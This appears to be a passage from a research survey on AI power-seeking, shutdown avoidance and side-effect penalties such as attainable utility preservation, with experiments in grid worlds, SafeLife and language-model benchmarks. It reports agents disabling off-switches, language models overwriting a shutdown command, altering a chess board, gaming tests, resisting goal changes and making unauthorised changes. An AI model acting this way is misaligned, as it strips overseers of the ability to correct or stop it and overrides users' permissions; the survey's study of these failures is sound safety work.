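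Turner and Tadepalli list exceptions to this result. It does not apply to agents that cannot be retargeted. It is less worrying for agents whose settings change only their immediate actions and not the final outcome, though such agents are also less useful. An agent that gains power to do what people want is not a concern either, but nobody yet knows how to ensure that a very capable agent is like this.

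### How much the theorems predict

Turner later joined the critics. In May 2023 he added a note to his own forum post *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He reasoned that real policies are not optimal and that reward functions are not goals, a point he had already argued in 2022. This is a serious objection to predicting an agent's goals by counting reward functions. It is a weaker objection to the key example, because reward can strengthen a habit of taking keys even in an agent without any goal. That habit would not necessarily extend to passwords or money.

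The word "most" is also open to dispute. The theorems count every rearrangement of rewards equally, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions and may be more likely to pick some arrangements than others. A commenter on Turner's post asked whether the results would still hold if simple reward functions were more probable than complicated ones. The person who replied thought similar results would probably hold, but later withdrew part of the argument for this. The designer of a particular training program doesn't have to settle what "most" means in general, because they can count how often taking the key improves the score.

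The tendency also depends on what the reward functions score. If a function can assign any value to any complete sequence of actions and observations, then in a predictable world every first action leads to equally many sequences, so no first action is best under more functions than another. According to the same post, the best behaviour would then look like random twitching. The tendency appears when the functions score what the agent observes or the state of the world, as in the examples with the vase and the key.

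A chess experiment recounted in the comments suggests that the effect also occurs outside proofs. Beal and Smith gave a chess program random values for positions, unrelated to how good the positions were. Versions that searched further ahead still beat versions that searched less far, because they tended to choose moves that left their own pieces with more legal moves. They favored these moves because a branch with more positions is more likely to contain the highest random value.

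Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, asked what follows if a trained agent acquires a goal. The training is compatible with any goal that makes the agent's training behaviour optimal. For instance, an agent trained on the game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level may head for the end and ignore a coin placed elsewhere. Competently pursuing a wrong goal in a new situation is called goal misgeneralisation.

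Training doesn't limit how a goal values states that never came up. Suppose the agent reaches a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and its goal makes shutting down the better choice. Swapping the value of shutdown with the value of a state the agent could visit again and again gives a new goal that fits the training equally well but makes carrying on the better choice. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals avoid shutdown, which is 90% when n is 9.

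Some of the assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar list are strong. They assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks it at random from all the goals compatible with its training, though real networks surely learn some goals more readily than others. They also assume that no reward is negative and that the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, which biases the comparison towards continuing to run. Lastly, they assume that the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Broad training makes this last assumption less likely to hold, but it can't cover every situation.

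Even a firm tendency to avoid shutdown would not show that agents take other people's things. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that they give no extended argument for this. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in many situations no option gives clearly more power than another, so the theory predicts nothing about what the agent will do. A ladder and a key, for instance, each give access to things that the other does not. According to the paper, the theory is more useful when an agent has a chance of near-absolute power.

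### Whose options the training protects

In the AXRP interview, Filan observed that a broken vase is bad because its owner can no longer use it, and asked why we should measure the robot's abilities rather than the owner's. Turner answered that the robot's abilities are much easier to specify. He added that if a person can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how much the person can lose. This argument fails if the robot gains enough power to prevent the person from correcting it.

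Turner also remarked that in a small grid world, an agent that maximized its power would avoid pushing a box into a corner. Filan pointed out that in the real world the same policy would mean gathering resources, and Turner agreed. Researchers therefore cannot use a grid world with nothing to gather to distinguish an agent that leaves things alone from one that would take them.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how an assistant that helps one person affects someone else nearby. Their grid worlds contain a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes out of people's way or into it. The user and the bystander walk to goals, and each goal reappears elsewhere once it is reached. The assistant learns to increase the user's empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions influence the state of the world some steps later. Empowerment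 is zero if the outcome is the same whatever the person does.

Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than under a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds. On identical layouts, the rate varied widely with the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants did not always do more damage. The simulated bystanders followed fixed policies, so they could not complain or adapt as people would. Still, the experiment shows that protecting one person's options can reduce another's even when nothing in training rewards harm.

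*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) trains agents whose objective is their own empowerment. In Crafter, a survival game, they learn to collect many kinds of material, build a crafting table to make tools, and dodge and kill enemies. In a larger version, they also build a house for defence. This objective rewards control directly, so the results do not show that ordinary tasks would produce the same behaviour. The agents' situation is closer to that of an agent that expects to learn its real task later, because that agent's score also rewards power.

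*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment in which hide-and-seek agents scored points only for hiding or finding each other. The hiders still learned to take control of movable blocks and lock them in place as barriers.

### Tests on language models

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked for power-seeking in seven frontier language models working as administrators of an isolated Linux system. Each session had ten tasks, each with a simple, sufficient solution and some temptation to go further. For example, one task was to create a user who could read the system logs but not change them. A model went beyond this task if it also gave itself unrestricted access without a password. The experiment's four conditions varied pressures such as a threat to terminate any model that passed fewer than 70% of the automated tests.

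Across 2,800 tasks, each model's estimated rate of power-seeking was between 0 and about 5%. Other language models judged the transcripts and tended to flag too many, so Azarm and colleagues corrected the rates using human judgements. When they explicitly prompted models to seek power, the judges detected it every time, which shows that the judges catch blatant cases but is weaker evidence that they catch subtle ones. Gaming the tests and resisting changes to the assigned goal were more pronounced problems than power-seeking. The study did not vary the models' training in a controlled way, so the low rates can't be credited to any part of it. Short maintenance jobs like these also offer less to gain from seeking power than long projects do.

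Earlier tests gave less direct evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes models that occasionally altered the board when playing chess against a strong program, especially when told that they could not win by normal play. In another test, models working through maths problems sometimes overwrote a shutdown command. A model could do either just to finish its task, so neither test shows an interest in power for later use.

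### Separating sparing from taking

Training will treat the vase and the key differently only if the score includes what the caretaker loses. Suppose she needs the key with probability u, and loses 20 points if she needs it and doesn't have it. If her loss counts in the robot's score, taking the key raises the expected score only when 20p − 2 > 20u, or p > u + 0.1. The robot then leaves the key if the caretaker is more likely to need it than the robot is, but can still take a spare that nobody uses. Going round the vase is as worthwhile as before, because it takes nothing from anyone. A small penalty for every step the robot holds the key would also encourage it to borrow the key and bring it back.

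Another change is to let damage, but not possessions, carry over to the next task. Before each new task, the training program would put the key back on its hook and leave any broken vase in pieces. The robot would then lose 2 points for taking the key early and gain nothing, while breaking the vase would still spoil a later task. But the robot could still prepare by unlocking the storeroom in advance or propping its door open. The program would have to undo such preparations too, and it may not be clear which changes count as preparations. Designers could also penalize both gains and losses in the agent's ability, or reward it for the options others have.

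All of these changes need training worlds that contain things worth taking, some that other agents rely on and some that anyone is free to take. In a simulation, the designer can calculate exactly what the caretaker loses because the designer wrote her reward function. A robot in a real building would have to judge this from clues such as a name on the tag, so the training rooms would have to contain the same kinds of clues.

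## Penalties computed from random goals

Building training worlds with all these features takes a lot of work, and the designer still can't be sure that the agent will learn the right habit. Another family of methods penalizes side effects directly. The agent has a single task, and the training program computes the penalty from a set of other reward functions, often random, called auxiliary reward functions. These serve only to measure what the agent could still achieve.

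### Attainable utility preservation

The best-known penalty of this kind is attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in *Conservative Agency* (2019). The method relies on option value. If designers later correct a faulty reward function, an agent that has kept its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will probably still be able to pursue the correct one.

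In its simpler form, the method trains the agent on this reward:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · (1/n) · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R is the task reward, n is the number of auxiliary reward functions, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect under auxiliary function i if it took action a in state s and then acted optimally under that function. As before, λ sets the weight of the penalty.

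Suppose a robot is standing in front of a vase, and breaking it would again save 2 points' worth of walking. There are three auxiliary functions. By chance, one rewards whole vases, one rewards shards and one rewards standing by the window. With made-up values, the robot's abilities might look like this:

| Auxiliary function rewards | Q if it does nothing | Q if it breaks the vase | Q if it starts to go round |
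|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vases | 10 | 2 | 9.8 |
| Shards | 9 | 9.5 | 8.9 |
| Standing by the window | 6 | 6.2 | 6.3 |

Breaking the vase changes the three values by 8, 0.5 and 0.2, an average of 2.9. Going round changes them by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, an average of 0.2. With λ = 1, the penalty for breaking the vase is 2.7 points larger, which outweighs the 2 points saved, so the robot goes round (ignoring the small penalties on later steps). With λ = 0.5, the difference is only 1.35 points, so the robot breaks the vase. Most of the penalty for breaking the vase comes from the first row. Breaking it now barely helps with getting shards, because a robot that does nothing can still break it a step later.

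The 2019 version also divided the penalty by the sum of the values for doing nothing, because the size of a random reward is arbitrary. This division makes it easy to calculate when λ is too large for the agent to do useful work. In the test worlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve nothing under any auxiliary function. Losing all of its previous ability counted as change, so the penalty was exactly λ. Finishing the task was therefore worth 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

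### Why gains in ability count too

Because of the vertical bars, the formula penalizes a gain in ability as much as an equal loss. Turner and colleagues justified penalizing gains with the case of shutdown, though nobody minds if a robot becomes better at its correct task. If people are about to switch a robot off, doing nothing leads to a state in which it can achieve nothing, so hiding from them increases its abilities relative to doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding, and people cannot correct a robot that hides. The full penalty also discourages the robot from taking the storeroom key, because holding the key increases what it can do.

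Comparing single steps misses most of this effect. Suppose an auxiliary function gives 1 point for every step the robot stays on, with γ = 0.996. Disabling the off-switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250 points. But a robot that does nothing now can still disable the switch on the next step, so doing nothing is worth 249 points and the penalty is just 1. Turner and colleagues solved this by using a model of the world to simulate several more steps of inaction after each choice. By the end of the simulation, the robot that did nothing is off and the robot that disabled the switch is still running, so the difference is the full 250 points. This requires a fairly accurate model, and the version of their agent without one disabled the switch.

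### Baselines and interference

An earlier measure, relative reachability, penalises only losses. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues introduced it in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). Let ρ(x; s) stand for how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and γᴺ if the trip takes N steps. The penalty for being in state x when the baseline state is b is

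d(x, b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(ρ(b; s) − ρ(x; s), 0)

where the sum runs over all |S| possible states of the world. Averaging over all of them makes the penalty grow with the damage, so setting the kitchen on fire costs more than breaking an egg. Attainable utility preservation generalises relative reachability, since its auxiliary functions can reward anything and not only arrival in one particular state.

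Krakovna and colleagues also built small environments to show how an agent behaves when its baseline is poorly chosen. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent interferes by taking the dish off the belt. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, it has no reason to interfere, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But this second baseline also leads an agent to put a vase it has rescued back on the belt.

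Turner and colleagues use a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. They tested this and other design choices in five small grid worlds, where the agent could permanently push a crate into a corner, bump into a pacing person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt, or block a pallet on its way to a person.

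| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Attainable utility preservation | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Same, starting state as baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Same, never having acted as baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Same, penalising only losses | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
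| Relative reachability | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

The auxiliary functions gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues reasoned that if the agent's abilities under different goals were unrelated, it would take an enormous number of such functions to find one resembling "have no side effects", but five were enough in the crate world. They also expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains, so the perfect row in the table is better evidence for those two choices than for random goals.

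Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in their 2020 paper on future tasks that the stepwise baseline also has a weakness. In their example, an agent has to open a door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Simulating inaction reveals the danger, so the agent is penalised for opening the door, but it cannot do its task otherwise. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the broken vase becomes the baseline and the agent gains nothing by closing the door. They recommended going back to comparison with a world in which the agent never acted. To stop the agent from putting a rescued vase back on the belt, the designer can give the task reward for every moment the vase is intact, not just for the rescue. They thought this was reasonable to expect of designers, since designers have to specify what the task is meant to achieve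 anyway.

Neither baseline helps where doing nothing is dangerous, as it is for the car on the motorway.

### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built the environment in *SafeLife 1.0* because they worried that methods could pass tests in tiny hand-made worlds just by fitting those worlds. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. An empty cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies if it has fewer than two live neighbours or more than three. These rules produce patterns that stay still, blink, travel or spread chaotically. The agent walks around the grid and can add or remove live cells next to it. It earns points for building patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. The grid also contains fragile green patterns, which do not affect the agent's reward. The side-effect score measures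 how much the green cells at the end of an episode differ from how they would have been without the agent, and a perfect score is zero.

Wainwright and Eckersley first trained agents without any penalty, on levels generated by a program. Side effects fell by 30 to 50% early on, as the agents learned to concentrate on their task. After that, the agents improved at the task but became no safer. This is close to a direct test of whether varied environments alone produce restraint. Theory predicts this result when no training reward depends on the green cells.

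A simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state reduced the damage in static levels but not in levels with spawners, which are objects that keep producing new live cells at random. In levels with spawners, the agent destroyed them rather than let them change the grid.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, brought attainable utility preservation to SafeLife. The small grid worlds had dozens of states, while SafeLife has billions, so learning a separate random reward for each state was out of the question. They generated a single auxiliary reward function in the following steps:

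1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps and stored what it saw.
2. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it, learned to reduce each view to one number. That number was the auxiliary reward, and nobody chose what it should represent.
3. Another network trained for a million steps to estimate Q for this reward.
4. The agent trained for 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus the penalty. λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, so that the agent could learn the task before the penalty became severe.

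Turner and colleagues compared this agent with four others. Two had no penalty; one was trained with PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and the other with the older DQN. The third had a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The fourth used a cruder auxiliary reward, a random weighted sum of the cells in view. The table compares the attainable utility agent with the PPO agent on the four tasks.

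| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

The first row may overstate how well the method works. In a separate set of runs on the same task with the same settings, the agent caused just over half of PPO's side effects and earned 98% of PPO's reward. Results also varied with which levels the program happened to generate.

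On the three tasks without spawners, the penalty for changed cells prevented side effects about as well as attainable utility preservation, or better, though that agent earned less reward. This is not surprising, because little moves in those levels and a count of changed cells is close to the side-effect score. On the task with spawners, the same agent wandered and usually earned no reward, so that task provides the strongest evidence for attainable utility preservation. The random weighted sum also cut side effects there, by 48%, but it made little difference on the other tasks.

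Turner and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 auxiliary functions. One worked well, but more than two worked poorly. In the 2019 experiments, by contrast, adding functions had reduced side effects. They suspect one is enough because destroying a pattern reduces what the agent can achieve under almost any goal. They did not know why adding more worsened the results. Poor estimates of Q may be part of the reason, since auxiliary rewards built from a larger compressed view were harder to learn and usually led to more side effects.

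They also found that their agent learned two of the four tasks better with the penalty than without it. The penalty may have happened to guide learning in a useful direction. This was their reply to the objection that avoiding side effects must make an agent worse at its task, which may be true of a perfect agent but not of one that is still learning. The objection still has some force, because among the denser green patterns the agent with the penalty took about 780 steps per episode, compared with 472 for PPO, and at high values of λ it stopped moving altogether.

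### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

In the examples with flowers and shards, the robot had to go through later tasks during training to learn that they might need the vase. Krakovna and colleagues instead had the training program estimate what later tasks would be worth and add that to the reward. In a world without chance, the bonus for being in state s is

β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · γ^N_i(s)

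Here F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and N_i(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to reach that task's goal. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ at every other step, as if each step had a small chance of being the last. Each later task is to reach a particular state of the world, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. β sets the weight of the bonus, and Krakovna and colleagues used the largest value that still let the agent finish its current task.

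The bonus makes the agent avoid breaking the vase, but also makes it take the sushi, because some possible later tasks involve the sushi and become impossible once the person has eaten it. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues added an imaginary second agent that follows a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, during the current task. Both agents then head for the later task's goal, and the real agent receives the bonus only when both have arrived. If the real agent needs n steps and the imaginary one needs n′, the bonus for that task depends on γ^max(n, n′).

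Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the imaginary agent could put flowers in the vase in 5 steps. The task contributes 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, if the real agent can also do it in 5 steps, and nothing if the real agent has broken the vase. The real agent gains nothing by being faster than the imaginary agent, so the task still contributes 0.59 if the real agent needs only 3 steps. The imaginary agent can never get the sushi, so tasks involving the sushi contribute nothing, even if the real agent takes it.

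Krakovna and colleagues proved that in a deterministic world, where nothing happens by chance, no behaviour earns more of this bonus than the baseline policy. The agent therefore has no reason to interfere except to do its task. In such worlds the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The agent with relative reachability disabled its off-switch in the 2019 test, so the future-task bonus probably would not prevent an agent from doing the same.

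Randomness in the environment makes the comparison harder. Suppose a person walks into the room in 10% of episodes and knocks over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone in those episodes and avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%, so it has to compare its effects with what would have happened in that same episode. A simulator can replay an episode with the same random numbers, but nobody can replay events in a real house. The paper also assumes a baseline policy and leaves open how to choose it.

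In the grid-world tests, an agent with no bonus broke the vase and pushed boxes into corners whenever this was quicker. A reward for being able to return to the starting state protected the vase but not the boxes, because every route to the goal changed something permanently. The future-task bonus prevented these side effects in the worlds where the program could compute it exactly. With the baseline policy, the agent also left the sushi alone.

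The exact method ran out of memory in the largest world, which had only three boxes and three coins. An agent that used a neural network to estimate the bonus left about one side effect per episode there, compared with three for the agent without a bonus. In the sushi world, the agent with the estimated bonus interfered in about 1 in 20 episodes when the method included the baseline policy, and in about 13 in 20 when it did not.

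### What this means for learned habits

These experiments show that random goals can substitute for the goals a designer failed to mention, at least in small worlds and in one game. But each agent had one task, and its reward penalised side effects throughout training, so the experiments don't show that training on many goals produces restraint.

These penalties give some idea of what an agent would learn if caution emerged from training. An agent trained on pairs of tasks, with no reset between them, would on average earn the reward that the future-task bonus estimates. If training worked perfectly, the agent would spare the vase, but it would also take the sushi, because no imaginary agent filters the real later tasks. A designer could get much the same protection as that filter provides by leaving out later tasks that other people's ordinary behaviour would have made impossible.

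In SafeLife, side effects tended to increase when agents trained on more levels. Turner and colleagues trained each agent on eight levels in most of their experiments and tested it on the same eight. They then raised the number to 16, to 32 and finally to a new level for every episode. At every number, even the worst version of the attainable utility agent caused less damage than PPO. With a new level every episode, one version reduced side effects considerably without losing reward. The trained policy does not compute the penalty when it acts, so this is some evidence that training with a computed penalty can teach an agent to limit side effects on unseen levels of the same game. Whether this would carry over to a different game is unknown.

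Turner himself later argued, in 2022, that reward does not automatically become the agent's goal. If he is right, training an agent on a reward that penalizes impact may not make it aim for low impact. The agent may only learn a habit, such as walking around green cells.

Krakovna and colleagues compared their bonus with teaching an agent through human feedback or demonstrations. They expected the success of teaching to depend on how diverse the situations were and how well the agent generalised from them, and they thought a built-in bonus would be more reliable. The two approaches can also be combined. In 2019, Turner and colleagues suggested that an agent could first learn to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. The value estimates from these tasks would serve as auxiliary functions for a more ambitious task, and the agent would be penalised for disturbing anything that mattered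 to the earlier ones. A variety of real tasks would therefore determine what the penalty protects, but Turner and colleagues did not test this.

### Methods and benchmarks since 2025

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language models. The paper identifies three limits of the original: it requires computing Q for every auxiliary function, it offers no principled way to choose λ, and it gives no guarantee about how often violations will occur. The new method replaces the Q functions with scores from other models, called overseers. A main model proposes several actions, the overseers score each one, and the penalty is the total difference between an action's scores and those of a cautious baseline action.

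The program adjusts λ after every step. If the step caused a violation, λ rises by η(1 − α), and otherwise it falls by ηα, where α is the violation rate the user will tolerate and η is a step size. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01, so λ holds steady when one step in ten causes a violation. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run violation rate stays at or below α if the baseline action is always safe and the overseers' scores always distinguish the other actions from it.

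They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures with labels for unethical actions. The main model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and five overseers running the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 watched for problems such as harm and dishonesty. In one game, violations fell from 21.5% of steps to 10.9%, against a target of 10%. The average reward fell from 54 to 49, which is well within the variation between runs. In a coding test with a deliberately misdirected agent, weaker models also kept the rate of unsafe changes close to the target, but the agent solved fewer problems.

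Each overseer looks for a particular kind of harm, so the goals here are no longer random. The cautious baseline in the game was the action with the fewest violations, so the method needs a judge that can already recognise violations. The method also operates while the agent is in use, so it doesn't rely on a habit learned in training. Overman and Bayati warn that controlling an average rate is poorly suited to very rare disasters.

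Other recent work uses the penalty as one part of a larger design. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five objectives in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having low impact and doing the task. Because the agent may not know the true state of the world, the penalty uses its beliefs to compare its expected abilities before and after an action. The paper proves its results mathematically but does not solve the practical problem of learning each objective accurately. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalises only losses, the choice that let an agent disable its off-switch in the 2019 test.

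*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that both attainable utility preservation and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. Penalties based on what other agents lose are a separate line of work.

Recent benchmarks for language-model agents measure side effects differently. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests whether coding agents completing a harmless request also delete unrelated files or weaken access controls. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, a program compares every change the agent makes with a list of the changes the user authorised. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage should not also comment on the internal ticket about it.

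Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs overall, with individual rates ranging from 5.5% to 25.9%. Among runs that met the user's goal, the rate was 12.8%, or 4.1% excluding ambiguous requests, for which the benchmark set no goal and the model should have asked a question before acting. The benchmark measures whether an agent had permission for its changes, not how much harm they did.

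Attainable utility preservation would probably miss many of these cases. An extra comment on a ticket is easy to delete and hardly changes what the agent can do later, so the penalty would be close to zero even though the user never asked for the comment.

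## Caution learned from uncertainty about the reward

A side-effect penalty applies equally whether or not the agent has seen similar environments before. People are more cautious in unfamiliar situations. A driver who meets snow for the first time slows down, although nobody has told her what speed is safe, and speeds up again once she knows how the car behaves.

An agent that can tell where its training left the reward uncertain could act cautiously there, but only if its designers make it give extra weight to the bad possibilities. If it just maximizes the average of the possible reward functions, it will still take any gamble that looks good on average.

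### The written reward function as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) worked out an early form of this idea in *Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, an engineer builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours getting there quickly and staying off the grass. Later the robot comes to a field of lava, which her function doesn't cover. If the robot takes the function literally, it will drive into the lava when the shortest path runs through it.

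Inverse reward design treats Alice's function as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she chose the function because it led to good behaviour in the world she had in mind when she wrote it. Each candidate for the true reward function is a set of weights w, one for each feature of the terrain, and the robot computes

P(w | Alice's function) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the robot's prior probability for w. φ counts how much of each feature a robot meets if it follows Alice's function in the training world, and β expresses how good a designer the robot takes Alice to be. Z(w) adjusts for how well the other functions she could have written would have done. The training world has no lava, so the lava count is zero and the lava weight drops out of both exp and Z. Alice's function therefore changes the robot's beliefs about grass but not about lava.

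Suppose a robot thinks a step on lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 points. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward treats lava as ordinary ground. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot sample reward functions from its beliefs and pick the route with the highest worst-case reward across them. Lava then counts as −10, so the robot avoids it. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the plausible functions.

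The method kept the robot out of the lava in simple grid worlds. It also worked when two sensors that had always matched in training gave different readings for lava, one identifying it as the target and the other as grass. The robot went to the square that both sensors identified as the target. In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still mostly avoided the lava if Alice had defined her reward directly on those numbers. The method did much worse if she had first trained a classifier to label squares as dirt, grass or target, and then defined her reward on the labels. The classifier could label a lava square as a target, and the labels left out much of the information the robot needed to detect what her reward function had left unspecified.

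### Training against the worst of several reward functions

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, got a similar effect without a model of the designer. Their method works as follows:

1. The agent collects examples of rewards in a familiar world.
2. The program trains many neural networks, called an ensemble, to predict those rewards. Each network starts from different random parameters and sees the examples in a different order. The networks end up agreeing about familiar inputs, but nothing forces them to agree about unfamiliar ones.
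3. When a new situation comes up, the program draws N of the networks and ranks them by how well the agent's current policy would score under each.
4. It averages the k networks with the lowest scores and shifts the policy a little towards actions that do better under that average.
5. It draws new networks and repeats the last two steps, 100 times in these experiments.

Setting k equal to N gives the ordinary average. Setting k to 1 and N to a large number comes close to planning for the worst case.

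Suppose the parcel robot finds a dust sheet spread across the hallway and has never seen one before. Three of four sampled networks predict that driving over the sheet is fine, as driving over rugs was. The fourth predicts a loss like the one for breaking a vase. With made-up rewards, the averages of the k lowest predictions are as follows.

| Action | Reward under the four networks | k = 4 | k = 3 | k = 2 | k = 1 |
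|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive across the sheet | 12, 10, 10, −12 | 5 | 2.7 | −1 | −12 |
| Edge round it | 6, 5, 5, 0 | 4 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Call somebody | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The robot drives across if k is 4, edges round if k is 2 or 3, and calls somebody if k is 1. Nobody has labelled any of these actions as safe.

The program works out the cautious policy afresh for each new situation. Only the reward predictions come from earlier experience, so the caution is not a heuristic learned in training.

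### From an obvious careful action to a hidden one

Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested the method on tasks in which the careful action is progressively harder to find. In the first, the agent sees a handwritten digit and has eleven actions. Ten each name a digit, and naming the right one gives 1 point. The eleventh always gives 0.25 points. The researchers call it "asking for help", but it has no special meaning to the agent.

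After training on 60,000 digits, the agent saw pictures of clothing and letters. An agent that trusted a single network chose the eleventh action for less than 2% of the clothing, because only one of its ten unreliable reward estimates had to exceed 0.25 for it to choose a digit instead. With k = 1 and N = 20, the cautious agent chose the eleventh action for 89% of the clothing and 68% of the letters, and it still named nearly all new digits correctly.

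This result occurred because the networks all made similar predictions for the eleventh action. Its reward never depended on the picture, so every network learned to predict about 0.25 regardless of the input, and still did so for a boot. For the other ten actions, the predictions for a boot differed between networks.

Those percentages come from policies computed for one picture at a time. When a single policy had to cover a whole set of pictures, the same agent asked for help with only 29% of the clothing and 6% of the letters. In this case the program picks the networks with the lowest scores over the whole set, and much of their disagreement cancels out because a network that predicts a bad result for one picture may predict a good one for the next. This matters for any agent that must use a single policy in a varied new environment.

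The second task has no help action. Naming digit a correctly earns a + 1 points, and naming it wrongly loses (a + 2)/9. Answering "9" can win 10 points or lose about 1.2, while answering "0" can win 1 or lose about 0.2. A blind guess loses 0.1 points on average whichever digit it names, so guessing a lower digit reduces the possible gain and loss without changing the average. When shown clothing, the cautious agents tended to name lower digits than the others did.

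In the third task, agents can again ask for help, but asking brings a reward only if a signal shows that help is available. Otherwise, it brings the same penalty as the worst wrong answer. The cautious agents often asked for help with clothing when the signal was on. When it was off, they never asked and made small bets instead.

The last task is a driving game on a grid. The agent earns 1 point for each space it moves forward, loses 2 for each space in the ditch, and loses points equal to twice its speed when it hits an obstacle. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches. Mohammedalamen and colleagues then put them on the road. Agents that optimised the average nearly always drove at full speed. Agents with a low k drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds. Some networks had generalised the collision penalty from the ditch to the road, and a low k gives those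 networks more weight.

Nobody told these agents to slow down or make small bets, so in that sense their caution did emerge. But the training rewards gave them a basis for it, through either a steady reward for asking for help or a penalty for hitting things in the ditch. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained on only 1% of the digits, lowering k no longer made the agent ask for help, because the networks had not yet learned that asking for help is reliably rewarded. With 10% of the digits, lowering k made the agent ask for help again, and the effect was stronger than with all the digits.

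The method is also a long way from practical use. It assumes that the agent knows exactly how its actions change the world and is uncertain only about the reward. The program has to evaluate each policy exactly in every state, and each digit experiment needed 2,000 networks.

### Caution learned across many environments

All the uncertainty in these experiments came from a single familiar environment. Two methods from 2020 instead used a range of training tasks or environments, and they differ in how much information about danger the agent received.

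Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, gave an agent two networks. One is an ordinary policy that learns each new task by trial and error. The other, the instinct network, stays fixed while the agent learns. It produces its own action and a number s between 0 and 1 for each direction of movement, and the agent carries out the mixture

s · (policy's action) + (1 − s) · (instinct's action)

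If the policy would move the agent 0.1 to the right, into a hazard, and the instinct network outputs 0.1 to the left with s = 0.2, the agent moves 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06, or 0.06 to the left.

Simulated evolution set the instinct network and the policy's starting point. In each generation, 480 agents had to learn to reach four goals they could not see while avoiding four hazard zones. The program scored them on how close they came to the goals and how often they entered a hazard while still exploring. The best tenth became the parents of the next generation.

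| Agent | Distance score (0 is best) | Hazard violations |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy and instinct | −3.9 | 0.05 |
| Evolved policy, no instinct network | −11.3 | 0.03 |
| Learning from scratch | −13.3 | 75.9 |
| Evolved pair with the instinct switched off | −8.2 | 8.6 |
| Evolved instinct with a random policy | −13.7 | 33.4 |

The second row shows that agents with only an evolved policy avoided hazards as well as those with an instinct network, but often failed to get near the goals. The instinct network let the agent explore freely enough to learn while still avoiding hazards.

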